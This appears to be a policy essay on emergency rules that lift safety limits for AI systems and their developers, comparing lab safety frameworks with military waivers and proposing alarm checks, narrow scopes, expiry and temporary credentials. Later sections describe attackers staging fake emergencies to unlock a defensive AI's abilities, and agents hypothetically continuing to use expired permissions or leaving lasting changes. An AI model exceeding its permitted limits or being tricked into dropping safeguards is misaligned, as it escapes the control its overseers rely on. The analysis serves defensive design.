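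In a 2025 comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Herd described their lawful defence measures as a stopgap that might buy months or years against AGI but would not hold against a truly superhuman AI. He thinks the only lasting options are probably to stop dangerous AI from spreading or to let a benevolent group take over. Either option would still need someone able to enforce it against rival states and rogue groups.

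| | Rogue group or escaped AI | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Few at first, but it can steal money and computing power | Comparable to the defender's, including its own advanced AI |
| Deterrability | Low, because it has little to lose | Moderate to high, if rivals can detect a dangerous project and threaten it credibly |
| Detectability | Low while it is small, higher if it needs many advanced chips | High for large data centres, low for secret software advances |
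| Restriction that hurts the defender most | Legal limits on searching and shutting down other people's machines | Safety rules that slow the development of stronger AI |

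## Rules that lift safety limits in an emergency

Safety limits that suit a defender in normal conditions may be too strict in an emergency. An emergency provision is a rule, written in advance, that lets a system or its developer exceed normal safety limits when stated conditions hold. It has five parts: the trigger (the conditions), the authoriser (whoever decides that the conditions hold), the scope (what the rule then allows), the expiry (when the permission ends) and the review (how someone later checks the decision).

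Some provisions lift a limit on one system's actions. For example, a defensive AI that may normally disconnect two servers might get permission to disconnect 200 during an attack. Other provisions relax a developer's standards, so that a company can train or release a model with weaker safeguards than it had promised. The first kind is easier to reverse when the emergency ends. An organisation can revoke a system's extra permissions in seconds, but weaker standards affect everyone who uses the model, and a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back.

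### Urgent military need

Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of most new autonomous weapons, but both the 2012 and 2023 versions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense.

The waiver gets a weapon into service faster, but it doesn't let a weapon already in service ignore its operator or attack new kinds of target. Supervised defensive systems that are exempt from the review don't need the waiver.

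Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver as a loophole the Pentagon had kept from the earlier policy, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained that there was little transparency. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so they didn't know how often the waiver was used.

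A vague definition can have the same effect as a waiver. Tan notes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a weapon that falls outside the definition skips the review without anyone having to claim an emergency. In June 2026, the White House ordered a revision of the directive, which could change both the definition and the waiver.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

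When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but these conditions don't include an end date for the adjustment.

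The clause makes some sense for defence. If attackers can already get what they need from a careless company's model, strict refusals by OpenAI's model do less to stop them and may mainly hinder defenders. But OpenAI could help defenders by giving vetted users more access, without relaxing its safeguards for everyone else.

The clause could also lead several companies to lower their standards together. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, four companies score 8, and a fifth releases a model that scores 3. Each of the four could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the fifth, and each could argue that its own change adds little to a risk that already exists. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework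 does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) criticises the document as a whole.

The earlier, 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a different kind of emergency rule, which required an internal advisory group to maintain "a fast-track process for handling emergency scenarios". A fast track speeds up a decision without lowering the standard it has to meet.

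OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the competitor clause, and in 2026 it mostly tightened its rules. In August it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The company doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so it is unknown whether the clause will remain.

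### A duty to pause that depends on a lead

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards it would need at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. Under the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

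The company's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, ties its promises to what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
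- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model roughly meets it if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if its contribution to research helps double the pace of AI progress.

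None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation most like a contest with an unrestricted attacker. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice to the company.

Anthropic has since delayed work by choice. In November 2026 it postponed the start of training for its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research that model's successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

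Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still opposes pausing AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues for slowing it down and for laws that would control its pace. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

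A company can misjudge how close or how careless its rivals are. Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often have too little information to tell which of the policy's scenarios applies. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's, because outsiders can test a model that a rival has released, whereas Anthropic's trigger depends partly on models that are still secret.

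Governments have before now wrongly feared that a rival was ahead. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and the United States was ahead.

### Nuclear weapons without the president's order

The United States also wrote emergency rules for its nuclear weapons in those years. In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defence without a further order from him. A broader authorisation followed in May 1957, and detailed instructions went to senior commanders in 1959. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published declassified copies of many of these documents.

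The commanders could use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and there was no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. An enemy therefore couldn't prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but a broken communications link could leave the decision to a military officer.

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet military action and couldn't reach the White House might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy nevertheless left commanders' delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in place, and Lyndon Johnson issued revised instructions in 1964.

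Those instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers had this changed in October 1968. Secrecy had left very few people able to notice this serious flaw.

The nuclear delegation let particular people take particular actions during an attack, while the three modern provisions relax the standards an institution sets for itself.

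| Provision | Trigger | Authoriser | Scope | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Skips most of the senior review of a new weapon | No end date | Little public information |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Allows weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the rival's | No end date | OpenAI assesses the risk first and announces the change |
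| Anthropic's lead condition | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic | Ends the duty to delay a highly capable model | No end date, but the duty returns if the lead does | Published risk reports, with outside reviewers |
| Nuclear delegation | An attack, with no time to reach the president | Senior commanders chosen in advance | Nuclear air defence and retaliation | No fixed end, and it outlasted Eisenhower's presidency | Secret review by later administrations |

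In each modern case, the institution that wants to move faster also decides whether the emergency is real.

### Ten false alarms for every real emergency

Even an impartial authoriser who lifts safety limits because of a single alarm will usually be wrong if emergencies are rare. Suppose a real emergency occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of emergencies but gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, the detector catches 99 of the 100 emergencies and gives 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

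In general, if p is the chance of an emergency on a given day, s the share of emergencies the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

A second check that is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91% of confirmed alarms would be real. The table shows how this percentage depends on how often emergencies occur.

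| Real emergencies | Alarms that are real with one check | With two checks | With three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 1% | About 50% | 99% |

Each check also rejects a few real emergencies, so the share missed rises from 1% with one check to about 2% with two and 3% with three.

The improvement depends on the second check being independent of the first. If it uses much of the same data and confirms half of the first detector's false alarms, only about 16% of confirmed alarms are real. The Patriot crews of 2003 had this problem when they saw little beyond the computer's conclusion. American officers did better on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live early-warning computers and appeared as a huge Soviet attack. They checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles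 and stood down.

A second check takes little work, but it delays the defender's response. The detector in the example gives about four alarms a year, so an analyst who needs ten minutes to check each one would spend about 40 minutes a year. In a real emergency, the defender's limits would stay in place for those ten minutes, which is far too long against the fastest intruders.

There are about ten false alarms for each real one, so the second check is worth having unless the delay in a real emergency does more than about ten times as much harm as lifting the limits by mistake. This comparison leaves out the extra 1% of emergencies that the second check misses. An automatic second check from a separate sensor could take seconds instead of minutes, but an attacker might find it easier to fool than a person.

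The defender also doesn't have to wait for the second check before every action. When an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, an action is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about ten times the harm that acting by mistake would cause. At 91%, it is worthwhile even if a mistake would cause almost ten times the harm that the action would prevent. The defender can therefore respond to the first alarm with reversible steps that would do little harm if the alarm were false.

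### Staged emergencies

An attacker who knows the trigger can try to set it off with a fake attack. The calculation above doesn't cover this, because it assumes errors happen by chance. In the example, real emergencies pass both checks about once every three years. If an attacker stages one emergency a year that fools both checks, only about a quarter of the emergencies that lift the limits will be real.

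The best protection is a check that the attacker can't reach. An analyst could phone staff at the affected site instead of relying on messages from a network that the intruder may control. The trigger also shouldn't depend only on losing contact with the people in charge, since an attacker can cut a phone line or flood an inbox. A rule that covers lost contact, as the nuclear delegation did, should therefore allow much less than a rule that requires a person to confirm the emergency.

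Limiting a rule's scope reduces what someone can gain by faking an emergency. The table gives an example of a narrow rule for a company network, with actions that managers have approved beforehand.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two separate detection systems report that an intruder has administrator access |
| Authoriser | The security manager on call, or the system itself if nobody answers within two minutes |
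| Scope | Disconnect up to 200 machines, or 20 if nobody answers, but never listed safety equipment; no deletion and no action on other people's computers |
| Expiry | 60 minutes, unless a second manager extends it in writing |
| Review | A person who took no part in the decision examines it by the next working day |

An attacker could still use this rule to interrupt the business for an hour, but not to erase records or turn the company's AI against somebody else. The narrow scope also limits the defense, since stopping a real intruder may require a response that isn't on the list.

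### Exceptions that become permanent

People often get used to an exception and stop asking for a reason to keep it. The Pentagon's waiver survived a major revision of the directive, and the nuclear delegation outlasted the president who approved it. Developers have an additional reason to keep an exception, because returning to stricter rules would cost them money while competitors carried on under looser ones.

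An emergency rule that expires by default puts the burden on those who want to extend it, but this helps only if renewal takes some effort. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Under American law, such an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents kept renewing this one for more than four decades.

The Pentagon's September 2026 memo on drone defences uses temporary permission for a different purpose, to let troops use equipment before the paperwork is complete. Officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if tests suggest a low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov also reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that a request unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent,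 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Those terms push officials towards saying yes, which suits a department that thinks it is moving too slowly. The opposite arrangement would be safer for lifting an AI's safety limits. An extension would need written reasons, and the permission would end if nobody replied.

Expiry works less well when a developer relaxes its own safety standards. A company can restore the filters on a model it hosts, but it can't undo what users learned or built while the filters were weaker. An emergency rule for developers should therefore exclude irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

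### Abilities that must exist beforehand

A system that can drop its safety limits in an emergency must already have the dangerous abilities those limits restrict. Someone who steals the system, or convinces it that there is an emergency, may be able to use those abilities.

A partial solution is to have a separate system control the AI's access to machines. The AI might know how to wipe a server but have no password that allows it. In an emergency, the separate system gives the AI a temporary password for the approved machines and cancels it later. Similarly, the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s so that the people holding a weapon couldn't necessarily use it.

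This arrangement protects against a model that wrongly decides an emergency has begun. It protects much less if the weights are stolen, because the thief can connect the model to other tools and train away its refusals. The objection therefore remains strong for abilities that are dangerous anywhere, such as designing a pathogen, but is weaker for disconnecting machines on one company's network, which requires access to that network but little specialist skill.

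### Whether models return to normal

No published test appears to measure whether a model returns to its normal limits after an emergency ends, and there are reasons to doubt that it always would. An AI agent works from a record of its earlier instructions and actions, and the record may still contain a permission that has expired. An agent halfway through a task may also treat the old permission as covering the rest of the task.

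Researchers could give an agent extra permissions for a fixed period and, after they expire, offer it tasks that would be easier with them. Some runs would include a clear message that the emergency was over, while others would leave the agent to check the clock. Comparison runs in which the agent never had the extra permissions would show how often it exceeds its limits anyway. If the agent stayed within its limits in all of 300 independent runs after the permissions expired, researchers could be 95% confident that its true failure rate under those conditions was below about 1%.

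Cancelling the temporary password makes the return to normal depend less on the model's behaviour. But the agent may have created new accounts, opened connections or changed security settings during the emergency, and these changes remain after the password is cancelled. The system that issues the password should record every change so that reviewers can find and reverse the ones the organisation no longer needs.
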